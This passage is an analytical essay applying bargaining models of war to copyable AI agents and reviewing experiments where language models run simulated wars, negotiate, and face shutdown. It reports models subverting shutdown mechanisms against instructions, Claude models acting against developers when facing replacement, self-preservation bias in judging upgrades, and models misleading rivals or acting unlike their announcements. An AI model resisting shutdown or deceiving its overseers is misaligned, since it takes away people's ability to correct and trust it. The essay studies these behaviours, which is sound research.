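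In this example, whether the attacker gains depends on whether the victim's hardware survives. Suppose each power starts with hardware worth 1, and retaliation destroys 90% of the attacker's hardware along with its inhabitants. If the surprise attack leaves the victim's hardware intact, the attacker ends up with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, more than it started with. If the attack destroys that hardware, the attacker is left with 0.1. A superorganism indifferent to death wouldn't count the deaths as a loss, but it would still be much poorer after a war that wrecked both sides' machines.

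In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies to Shulman that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Species and human organizations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. Copies that adapt to different tasks may also come to want different things. Shulman's solution is to replace them regularly with fresh copies of one saved state, but then the group would lose much of what its members had learned. Hanson also points out that even perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination. If he is right, a large power made up of copies would probably include many that objected to losing 90% of the group.

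### The cost of losing

In the model, each side bears its costs of fighting whether it wins or loses, but many of the worst losses in a war fall only on the loser. A backup that protects the loser can narrow or widen the bargaining range, depending on what the loser would have kept in a peaceful settlement.

In the first case, two agents dispute some extra computing power that neither needs to survive. It is worth 1 to each agent, and each values its own existence at 0.36. Any settlement leaves both running, but the winner of a fight would erase the loser. If the odds are even, each agent's expected loss from erasure is 0.18. Damage that occurs whoever wins adds 0.02, which brings each agent's cost of fighting to 0.2. The range of deals that both prefer to fighting is as wide as the two agents' costs combined, or 0.4. Backups that survive defeat remove the 0.18 loss for each agent, which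 narrows the range to 0.04.

Now suppose the agents are fighting over the computers they run on. An agent that loses them all is erased, whether it loses them by force or by agreement, so the risk of erasure gives neither agent an extra reason to settle. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and damage again lowers each agent's payoff by k = 0.02, so the range of deals that both agents prefer to fighting is 0.04 wide.

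Then give each agent a backup on a safe server, where it can achieve a fraction s of what it wants even if it loses everything else. Defeat is now worth s instead of 0. Peace leaves the safe server alone too, so a share x of the disputed computers is worth s + (1 − s)x in total. A will accept that share if

s + (1 − s)x ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × s − k,

which simplifies to

x ≥ p − k/(1 − s).

The stakes shrink to 1 − s because the rest is safe whatever happens. Fighting still does the same damage, so each side's cost relative to the stakes rises from k to k/(1 − s). With k = 0.02 and s = 0.5, this relative cost doubles to 0.04, and the range of deals that avoid fighting widens from 0.04 to 0.08. If A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand and is uncertain about p by ±0.1, the chance of fighting falls from 80% to 60%.

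A backup may also reduce the damage k, for instance by saving the agent the work of rebuilding itself. The range narrows overall only if k falls by a larger fraction than s. With s = 0.5, the backup would have to cut k by more than half.

Everything changes if the settlement itself requires an agent to give up its backup. Suppose a rival will make peace only if A deletes the copy on the safe server. At even odds, fighting is worth

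0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.73

to A, because A might win and would keep the backup if it lost. A will therefore insist on at least 73% of the computers, while a rival with no backup of its own would concede at most 52%.

| The dispute | Width without backups | Width with backups |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power, and the winner erases the loser | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| The computers the agents run on, and peace leaves backups alone | 0.04 | 0.08 |
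| The computers the agents run on, and peace requires deleting backups | 0.04 | No deal possible |

The first row is closest to the usual worry about copyable agents. The second row might describe an AI system that fears replacement, if a promise to preserve the system made defeat less bad for it. This would help only if the system believed the promise would be kept after a peaceful surrender as well as after a fight.

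### Very large ambitions

The fraction s depends on how much the agent wants. Suppose its backup can keep running a business worth $1 million, and a fight would do $40,000 of damage. If everything the agent wants is worth $2 million, then s = 0.5, k = 0.02 and the relative cost of fighting is 0.04. If the agent instead wants control of computing power worth $1 billion, and one fight could decide whether it gets it, then s = 0.001, k = 0.00004 and the relative cost is also about 0.00004. The range of deals that avoids fighting is then a thousand times narrower, because surviving a loss would give the agent almost none of what it wants and the damage is tiny relative to the stakes.

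The range of deals could stay wider for two reasons. First, a fight over a larger prize may do more damage. If it destroys a tenth of whatever is in dispute, the cost stays at about 0.1 of the stakes however large they get. Second, most fights would decide something much smaller than everything the agent wants.

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) proposes that an AI's aggression depends on how well it expects to do by cooperating, compared with attacking and either succeeding or failing. A backup makes a failed attack less bad for the AI. Shulman's suggestions for reducing the risk include building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy.

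The bargaining model shows why this could help. Suppose an agent can do everything it wants with 30% of the prize, and the value of any smaller share is proportional to its size. A costless fight at even odds gives the agent a 50% chance of full satisfaction, so it will accept half of what it needs, or 15% of the prize. If its rival has the same needs, both will accept any division that gives the agent between 15% and 85%. That range covers 70% of the prize, even though fighting is costless.

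### Spreading risk over many copies

An agent with modest wants behaves much like a risk-averse one, and having many copies can reduce risk aversion. In the earlier example with square-root values, a single dispute at even odds left a range of acceptable deals from 0.25 to 0.75, even though fighting was free. Suppose instead that an agent has copies in 100 separate disputes, each over a prize worth 1, and applies the square root to its total winnings. If it fights them all, it will win about 50, and nearly always between 40 and 60. The risk is so small relative to the total that the agent would refuse any settlement below about 0.499 per dispute. If its rivals are in the same position, the width of the range in each dispute shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.0025.

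This works only if the fights are independent. If one shared flaw decides all 100 fights, the agent wins either everything or nothing, and it is again willing to settle for 0.25 per dispute. An agent whose copies are all alike may therefore have to be more cautious than one whose copies differ.

Hanson thinks evolution among uploads would favor roughly risk-neutral values about long-term wealth, up to nearly the total wealth of the world. He says this seems to imply roughly logarithmic values for each short period's outcome, meaning that halving one's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good. A family of copies would have reason to value outcomes this way because it reinvests what it earns, and if it lost everything it would have nothing to reinvest.

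Suppose two such families dispute a prize worth 1, and a fight would be costless with even odds. If each has other wealth of 1, both prefer a deal to fighting when it gives each side between 0.41 and 0.59. If each has other wealth of 100, the range of such deals is only about 0.0025 wide. By this reasoning, copyable agents would be close to risk-neutral in small disputes and cautious in fights that could ruin them.

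### Preferences that narrow the range

Even an agent with no backup may have little to lose from a fight because of what it wants. Jesse Clifton calls such preferences "conflict-prone" in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) These preferences include spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk. They shrink the set of outcomes that agents prefer to conflict, which makes private information and broken promises more dangerous. It also makes two sides more likely to fail to coordinate on a deal, for instance because each has committed itself to a demand that the other can't accept.

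Spite narrows the range because harm to the rival partly makes up for the agent's own losses. Suppose A counts every unit that B has as a loss of σ units to itself, so that it values a share x at x − σ(1 − x). If fighting costs A an amount k_A and B an amount k_B, A prefers a settlement to a fight when

x − σ(1 − x) ≥ (p − k_A) − σ(1 − p − k_B).

Rearranging gives

x ≥ p − (k_A − σk_B)/(1 + σ).

The last fraction is A's effective cost of fighting. If both sides have material costs of 0.2 and σ = 0.5, each has an effective cost of about 0.07, and the range shrinks from 0.4 to 0.13. At σ = 1, A's effective cost is zero if both sides suffer equal damage.

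A backup for the victim makes a spiteful attack less attractive. If fighting costs A 0.02 and B 0.2, then at σ = 0.5 A's effective cost is −0.05, so A would rather fight than accept a split at the odds. If a backup lowers B's cost to 0.02, A can no longer do B much harm, and A's effective cost rises above zero. But B will then concede much less. If only A is spiteful, the range of deals that avoids fighting narrows from 0.15 to 0.03.

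Clifton describes an unforgiving agent as one that would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two such agents that prefer different settlements will fight, although neither chose to commit itself to its demand. In a simple bargaining model by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, evolution can preserve a minority of agents like this if being more rational is costly. Backups would presumably make them more dangerous, since destroying one copy would not end the punishment.

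In the extreme cases, conflict has no cost for at least one side. An agent driven purely by spite, for example, would act as if its only aim were to make its rival worse off. Clifton considers such cases "prima facie quite unlikely" and worries more about milder versions that make other causes of conflict worse. Similarly, a backup that removed every cost of fighting is hard to imagine, but one that removed most of them could still leave the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting too narrow to absorb an error about the odds of winning.

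Training could accidentally produce conflict-prone preferences. If developers keep the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit by giving up one point to make its opponent lose three. Its score falls, but its rank may improve. Biologists have proposed a similar explanation for how spite evolves in animals.

Negotiators often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, even when a deal could benefit both. An AI that tried to infer people's values from this behavior might mistake the error for spite. Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward spite, and developing tests to detect it.

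### Would digital minds fight more wars?

Hanson saw "no clear military implications" in uploads, apart from the general dangers of rapid change. In his view, backed-up soldiers are another example of cheap labor, and we can infer little from them about whether attacking is cheaper than defending, or how fast a country can build up its forces compared with how fast its economy grows. Both questions matter because the answers determine first-strike advantages and shifts in power. But cheaper soldiers also reduce the cost of fighting, which matters in its own right when strength is uncertain.

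Bostrom and Shulman are more worried, because digital minds may be easier to conquer profitably. Massacring a human population destroys much of what the country produces, but an invader that hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over its production. If a fight would then destroy 2% of the prize instead of 20%, the range of deals that avoids fighting narrows from 0.2 to 0.02, even if both sides are sure to survive.

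Whether such a conquest is possible depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing power. If computing power is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilize international politics. They tentatively find some reason to believe that computers can be made secure.

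The speed of digital minds would add to the danger. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions keep happening at their usual rate, but in digital time, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them. One of the uploads in Hanson's scenario runs about 260 times as fast as a human. If a society of such minds had a major war every 50 years of its own time, humans would see one about every ten weeks.

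Shulman also thinks copying could help keep the peace. Rival powers could form joint teams of copies to inspect each other for treaty violations, then reset the inspectors to a saved state so that they couldn't pass on military secrets.

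## How do current AI models act when war, shutdown or a failed deal would cost them little?

Most current AI agents run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, reason and choose actions. The worry about low conflict costs partly depends on the common claim that such agents don't fear death. Only experiments can show how the models behave, because they learned from text by people who do fear death and developers then trained them further. Researchers have put models in charge of simulated wars, threatened them with shutdown and had them haggle over prices. The results show no general indifference to costs, but the same model can settle nearly every sale and refuse every concession in a nuclear crisis.

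### Decisions about war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to act as the leader of a nuclear-armed power and say, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether it would order an invasion. The five scenarios resembled recent wars. Chupilkin switched seven facts in each scenario between two settings and ran each of the 128 resulting versions 100 times. The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50.

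| Change in the scenario | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory of at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +22.9 |
| Universal instead of limited international condemnation | −8.9 |
| At least 10,000 military deaths instead of at most 1,000 | −7.6 |
| Economic loss of at least 5% of GDP instead of at most 2% | −6.5 |
| At least 10,000 civilian deaths instead of at most 5,000 | −5.7 |

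The seventh fact, whether the opportunity to attack was about to pass, made little difference. Chupilkin summarizes the effect of the costs as around half that of domestic support or victory, but each cost alone moved the score only 22% to 39% as much.

A rough conversion into the terms of the bargaining model suggests that the AI model gives costs considerable weight. In the bargaining model, fighting is worth p − c, the chance of winning minus the cost, so a cost can be measured as the fall in the chance of winning that would be equally bad. A rise of 40 percentage points in the chance of victory adds 22.9 to the score, or about 0.57 per point. The extra military deaths lower the score as much as a 13-point fall in the chance of victory would, so their cost is about 0.13. The four costs add up to about 0.5.

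All of these losses fall on other people. GPT-4o-mini had nothing of its own at stake, but the losses still weighed substantially against invading in its answers. An agent like this could prefer a wide range of deals to fighting even if it placed no value on its own survival.

The weight given to each factor differs between models, though. Chupilkin repeated one scenario with four other models. GPT-4o almost never favored invasion, with an average score of 2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39. High military deaths lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 17 points. A high chance of victory also lowered it, by 8 points, which doesn't fit the bargaining model. All five models are now old.

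### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers in 21 matches. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

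| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents that pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once.

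Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which happened about 7% of the time. The models made 268 nuclear threats and strikes, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

Agents that never concede anything won't reach a deal, however wide the range of deals both sides would prefer to fighting. Payne suggests that training may have made it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The game itself may also have discouraged concessions. Every match ended with a winner, so compromise seems to have brought little reward, and the millions of simulated deaths had no consequences outside the game.

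The clearest change in behavior came with deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games and lost every match, but in games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. A leader who is sure to lose at the deadline gives up nothing by gambling before it, so this roughly matches the bargaining model's prediction for a side to which peace is worth nothing. Payne warns that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effect may not be due to time pressure alone.

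When models only give advice on a single decision, they are much less likely to choose nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 76 crisis scenarios. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

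GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of these answers, but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because a game lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the model many chances to use them. The rest presumably arises because the model was playing a leader in a contest instead of advising one.

### An incentive to attack first

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two copies of a model choose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Each does best by attacking a peaceful rival and worst by being attacked while peaceful, but both prefer lasting peace to a mutual attack. Fearon's two gunslingers are in the same position. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a version of Claude Sonnet and a version of Gemini, and each played every variant 20 times.

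| Variant | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, ten rounds known in advance | 100% |

Most of the attacks in the first variant came in the first round. The result for a known number of rounds is what standard game theory predicts. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

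Non-binding messages reduced the number of attacks, which is encouraging for agents that can communicate. But the prompt ranked the outcomes and didn't include how much worse one was than another, so the experiment can't show whether the models would attack more often if a fight did less damage. Giving the outcomes numerical values would be an easy way to test this.

### Shutdown and replacement

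*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes tests in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. They did so in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

These results show that AI systems sometimes resist shutdown, but not that they fear it. A model that cares only about its task also has a reason to resist, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Such a model would lose little if a copy took over its work, unlike a model that fears shutdown. To distinguish the two motives, researchers could tell some models that an identical copy will resume from the same point and check whether they resist less.

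Another test, the TBSP benchmark, measures bias in how models judge their own replacement. *Existential Indifference* credits it to Migliarini and colleagues. A model decides whether to go ahead with a software upgrade, sometimes as the system already in use and sometimes as the proposed replacement. A model counts as biased toward self-preservation if it invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement. Comparing the two roles is more informative than asking a model whether it minds being replaced, because an honest assessment of the upgrade should be the same in both.

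Anthropic has seen similar behavior in its own tests. According to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), some Claude models took misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against their developer's intentions, when they faced replacement by a newer version and the tests gave them no other recourse. Anthropic lists this among the risks of retiring models.

### Stored weights as a kind of backup

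Anthropic responded in part by making retirement less final. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's commitment to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model again. Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number, whereas a stored model only takes up space.

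Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. According to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it was the first model to go through the full retirement process, which includes an interview about how the model sees its own retirement. In *Model deprecations*, a page for customers, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

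How much less a model loses in retirement if its weights are saved depends on its goals. A model with unfinished work gains only a chance of continuing later. Weights are also a less complete backup than a copy of an agent's whole state, because they leave out its notes and recent history.

The commitment as quoted doesn't depend on a model's conduct, so a model that believed the commitment would not need to resist replacement to save its weights. Developers could check whether the commitment works by running the same replacement test with and without it.

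### How often do negotiations between models fail?

In most negotiation experiments, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The buyer has a maximum and the seller has a minimum, each usually hidden from the other side. Any price between these limits is better for both than no sale, so the gap between them corresponds to W.

Current models nearly always find a price both sides accept. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and 98.9% ended in a deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where models run a simulated business for a year, only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers failed. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a simulated opponent. When a deal was possible, 12 of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reached one at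 least 95% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, did so 52% of the time.

Some of these deals should not have happened, because they lost money for one side. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted such contracts in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

The high success rates are weaker evidence about conflict than they seem, because a trade that falls through doesn't start a fight. Neither side can take the goods by force, so holding out offers no chance of winning everything. Some of the experiments also make agreement easy. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found deal rates between 97.5% and 100% for five models, whether or not each side knew the other's limit. But in their scenario about a bag of rice, the seller's minimum is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum is between $2.10 and $3.00,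 so both can always accept $2.10. Similarly, a fixed split can always prevent a fight when only the costs of fighting are uncertain.

Training can make models less willing to settle. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize their own profits against each other, their combined profit fell. Every deal in the experiment preserved the whole gain from trade, so the lower total means that valuable deals fell through. Today's models agree readily, but that might change if companies train their agents to win negotiations.

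### What happens as the range narrows?

None of these experiments seems to change only the width of the range of acceptable deals and report how often deals then fail. Some use a single range throughout, such as $225,000 to $235,000 in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025). Others change the width along with something else.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations between five models, sorted by how much the buyer could pay. Buyers with low limits usually had a narrow range of possible deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 80% of its possible deals in the second-lowest fifth of cases and 90% in the highest. OpenAI's o3 closed between 97% and 99% in every fifth. This suggests that a wide range makes up for weak bargaining but matters little to a good negotiator, although cheap and expensive goods may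 also differ in other ways.

A variant of TERMS-Bench comes closer to testing the effect of the range's width relative to uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues replaced their artificial prices with real ones from Amazon, which made the range about ten times narrower relative to all the prices the agents could propose. The stronger models tended to do better than before and the weaker ones worse. However, the agents could also see a reference price for each product, which indicated roughly where a deal might lie, so the narrow range did little harm to models that could locate it.

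A direct test would need to vary the width and the uncertainty separately, in a game where failure means a fight. Two agents could divide 100 points. If they failed to agree, a random draw would give all 100 to one of them, and each would pay a fixed cost. Agent B would know the exact odds, while agent A would know them only to within ε. If A made a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, the formula 1 − W/(2ε) predicts these rates of fighting:

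| A's uncertainty about the odds (ε) | W = 0.4 | W = 0.1 | W = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 80% |

Playing 100 games for each combination would take 900 games, less than a tenth of what Liang and Xu ran, and would keep the margin of error to at most about ten percentage points. If fights became more common in the top row as the range narrowed, the models would be failing for reasons the theory leaves out, as people often do. If fights stayed rare in the bottom row, the models' readiness to settle would be stronger than the incentive to gamble.

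The same game could test the premise about death. In one version, the agent's user would lose points if the agent fought. In another, the losing agent's instance would be deleted, with a backup kept in some runs but not others. An agent that doesn't mind deletion should make the same demands whether or not it has a backup.

### Roles and instructions

GPT-5.2 reached a deal in at least 98.8% of its negotiations in the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, but never made a concession in Payne's simulated crises. A model doesn't seem to have one fixed cost of conflict across tasks, and its behavior depends heavily on its assigned role.

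In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language models told to be aggressive or to care about fairness bargained on behalf of vehicles. They reached agreement in 69% of 1,080 attempts, a far lower rate than in the price negotiations. Agents told to care about fairness generally agreed more often than two aggressive agents did.

Less obvious features of a prompt also affect what models recommend. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, seven of the eight models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons most often when they were advising North Korea, with the rest of the text identical. Three models recommended this more often after reading that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was one possible response. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some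 models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

Liang and Xu found that how patient the prompts made the two sides accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in who got the better deal. An owner can therefore make an agent bargain as if delay were less harmful than it is. Owners could presumably also change how an agent treats a fight, by telling it how heavily to count the damage. If so, the range of deals between two AI agents would depend partly on their instructions, whether or not they had backups.

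Instructions can also make an agent give way too easily. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newer models in these experiments, negotiated with the leader of another group of campers over how to divide food, water and firewood, and was scored on the two groups' combined points. Claude proposed a split worth 39 points, but when the other leader threatened to leave, it offered to accept one worth 37, adding, "I won't let us walk away over this." The other leader would have accepted the 39-point split if Claude had repeated it. This is only one case, from a task that rewarded agreement, but the behavior is the opposite of that in Payne's games.

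### Do models do what they say?

The evidence suggests that developers can't reliably predict how a model will act by asking it whether it minds being shut down or would rather settle than fight.

In Payne's crises, the models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 had announced 84% of its low-level actions, but before 70% of its mid-level actions it had announced something milder. GPT-5.2 described a campaign of several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and strictly limited.

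Models also mislead each other about what they would accept. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another model rate the honesty of negotiators that knew both sides' limits, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. The averages were all between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". Two agents that bargain this way would stay uncertain about each other's limits even if they talked at length.

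*Existential Indifference* looks at how models write about their own end when nobody is threatening them. It predicts that a model that writes about its end with acceptance would not resist shutdown. To test this, researchers would have to give the same models both the writing task and a shutdown test, and a model that recognizes the test might behave differently than it would in a real shutdown. Interviews with retiring models also record only what a model says about retirement, not what it would do to prevent it.

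## Do cheap cyber attacks and uncrewed weapons lead to more fighting?

Even without backups, an AI agent can fight inexpensively if it can attack with software or drones. But inexpensive attacks may still do a lot of damage, and in the bargaining model, each side's cost of fighting includes the damage it suffers from its rival's attacks as well as what it spends on its own.

Suppose A can attack B's computers at a cost to itself of 0.01. The attacks would cost B 0.3, and B cannot hit back. At even odds (p = 0.5), A will accept any share above 0.49, and B will concede up to 0.80. The range of deals is still 0.31 wide, even though A will accept at most 0.01 less than p.

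| Situation | Cost to A | Cost to B | Width W | Chance of fighting if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A can attack, and attacks do serious damage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22.5% |
| Both can attack, and attacks do serious damage | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0% |
| Both can attack, and attacks do little damage | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 90% |

The last column assumes that B knows the odds and A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. The range nearly closes only when both sides can attack cheaply and absorb attacks cheaply. (Cheap weapons that do serious damage can still be dangerous if surprise greatly improves the attacker's odds.)

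Many cyberattacks today do little lasting harm. An article in War on the Rocks notes that they are generally less destructive than conventional attacks, which can make them seem easier both to use and to absorb. But attacks that do little damage also seldom win much. A Small Wars Journal article (2026) on three recent conflicts involving Russia, Hamas and Israel found that cyberattacks had caused no more than tactical disruption. A cyberattack that can't settle who gets the prize is a third option, between peace and war, that the basic bargaining model leaves out.

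### Attacks that take the place of war

The political scientist Peter Schram uses the word "hassling" for limited attacks that slow a rival's growth without defeating it. In 2007 Israel disabled Syria's air defenses electronically and bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building. The raid set back Syria's nuclear program, but the government stayed in power and could have tried again. Schram (2021) argues in *Hassling* that such attacks can prevent a larger war, because a state that can slow its rival has less reason to start a preventive war.

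*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) gives a model for working out when this happens. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise from p to p + t unless B interferes. B can go to war now, or it can hassle A, which reduces the rise by h at a cost of h²/F, where F measures B's skill at hassling. If there is no war, B then offers A just enough to keep the peace, p + t − h − c_A.

Each small increase in h saves B the same amount of the prize, but costs it 2h/F times as much. B therefore stops at h = F/2, where the hassling has saved it F/2 and cost it F/4. Comparing the result with war shows that B goes to war only if

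t > c_A + c_B + F/4 = W + F/4.

Without hassling, this is Powell's condition for preventive war. Hassling lets B tolerate F/4 more growth.

Suppose A's chance of winning a war is p = 0.5, and war costs are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. If A's chance of winning is about to rise by 0.6 and B can't hassle, B goes to war. A then gets 0.1 on average and B gets 0.4. If B can hassle with a skill of F = 0.5, it hassles instead, which cuts A's rise by 0.25 at a cost of 0.125. A ends up with 0.45 and B with 0.425, so both do better than in a war.

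Hassling saves less when war costs are low. If B could undo all of A's growth at a cost of k, it would prefer that to war only if k were less than W. With war costs of 0.4 and 0.1, B would prefer a hassling campaign that costs 0.1 to war, but with war costs of 0.02 each, it would rather fight. Cheap cyberattacks are therefore a better substitute for war where war costs are still high, as they are between nuclear powers, than between two copyable agents.

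*Hassling as Money Burning* gives another reason low-level attacks might prevent war. If the attacks would continue after a war, the winner would gain less, so a declining power would have less reason to start one.

### Stronger sides that fight less

Fey and Ramsay's theorem implies that when only a side itself knows its costs of war, it is at least as likely to end up at war if those costs are low as if they are high. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, show that this can be false when there is a third option besides war and a peaceful settlement.

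In one of their examples, a challenger does something that harms a defender, such as building a reactor. The challenger doesn't know whether the defender is weak or strong. The defender can accept the harm, hassle the challenger or go to war.

| Defender's payoff | Accept | Hassle | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defender | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Strong defender | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Only the weak defender goes to war, even though the strong defender would do better in one. The strong defender prefers to hassle the challenger, perhaps because it knows of flaws in the challenger's software that would help it in a war but help even more in a precise cyberattack. Without the option to hassle, both would go to war.

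Whether an advantage makes war more likely therefore depends on how much it also helps with hassling. Kenkel and Schram find that the usual pattern, in which stronger sides fight more, is guaranteed only if the stronger sides are worse at hassling, or only slightly better. Skill at hacking could increase the gain from hassling more than the gain from war. A backup probably does the opposite, because it protects an agent in a fight for survival but adds little to a small hack that wouldn't threaten the agent's existence. War is therefore a greater worry when an agent gains a backup without becoming a better hacker.

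### When better hassling leaves both sides worse off

So far, A's growth has been fixed. In Schram's full model, A chooses how fast to grow, and growing doesn't directly reduce its payoff. A wants to grow as much as it can without provoking a war, but it doesn't know exactly how good B is at hassling.

If A knew how good B was at hassling, A would grow until B was just short of attacking. B would then get no more than it could expect from war, however good it was at hassling. B gains from hassling only when A holds back because it is unsure of B's skill.

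In one of Schram's numerical examples, B has the lower of two skill levels with 20% probability and the higher one otherwise. At first the levels are 0.5 and 0.7. A can safely grow by 0.625, or it can grow by 0.675, which provokes a war if B has the lower skill level. The extra 0.05 isn't worth a 20% chance of war, so A grows by 0.625.

Then B's abilities visibly improve, to 0.6 or 1.3. The safe level of growth rises only to 0.65, but A can now grow by 0.825 if it is willing to risk war with a less skilled B. This time A takes the risk. Working out the payoffs from Schram's numbers gives the following:

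| | Before B improves | After B improves |
|---|---|---|
| A's growth, before hassling | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Chance of war | 0% | 20% |
| A's average payoff | 0.395 | 0.24 |
| B's average payoff | 0.44 | 0.40 |

When B becomes highly skilled at hassling, both sides end up worse off, because B does much more damage to A and A stops holding back against B.

B can also end up worse off when its skill becomes more predictable, even if nobody goes to war. In another of Schram's examples, B's skill is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.0, and these two levels then rise to 0.8 and 1.1. Because the levels are now closer together, A has less reason to be cautious and increases its growth from 0.625 to 0.7. B then hassles A more, and each side's average payoff falls by 0.025.

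Schram's example of the first problem is Saddam Hussein, who kept weapons inspectors out of Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. In 1998 the United States had responded to similar behavior with four days of bombing. Saddam later told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he had worried more about inspectors revealing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. Schram argues that America's skill at limited strikes led Saddam to gamble that he would face nothing worse. Schram concedes that we can't know whether Saddam would have been more careful if the United States had been worse at bombing.

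Hassling that is almost free and almost certain to work could instead lead to less fighting. Schram notes that if Israel could reliably destroy any reactor its neighbors built, they might stop paying for reactors.

### Drones are easier to send and easier to lose

To find out whether cheap weapons lead to more fighting, researchers have to measure both how often states use force and how far each incident escalates. The evidence on drones suggests one can rise while the other falls.

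The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, asked people about a territorial dispute in 2016. Half of them read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports these results for 259 Americans:

| Share who approved of | Drones | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending one into disputed territory, with a 50% risk of losing it | 52% | 42% |
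| Shooting down one sent by the other country | 72% | 45% |
| Shooting down the next enemy aircraft after losing one | 23% | 64% |

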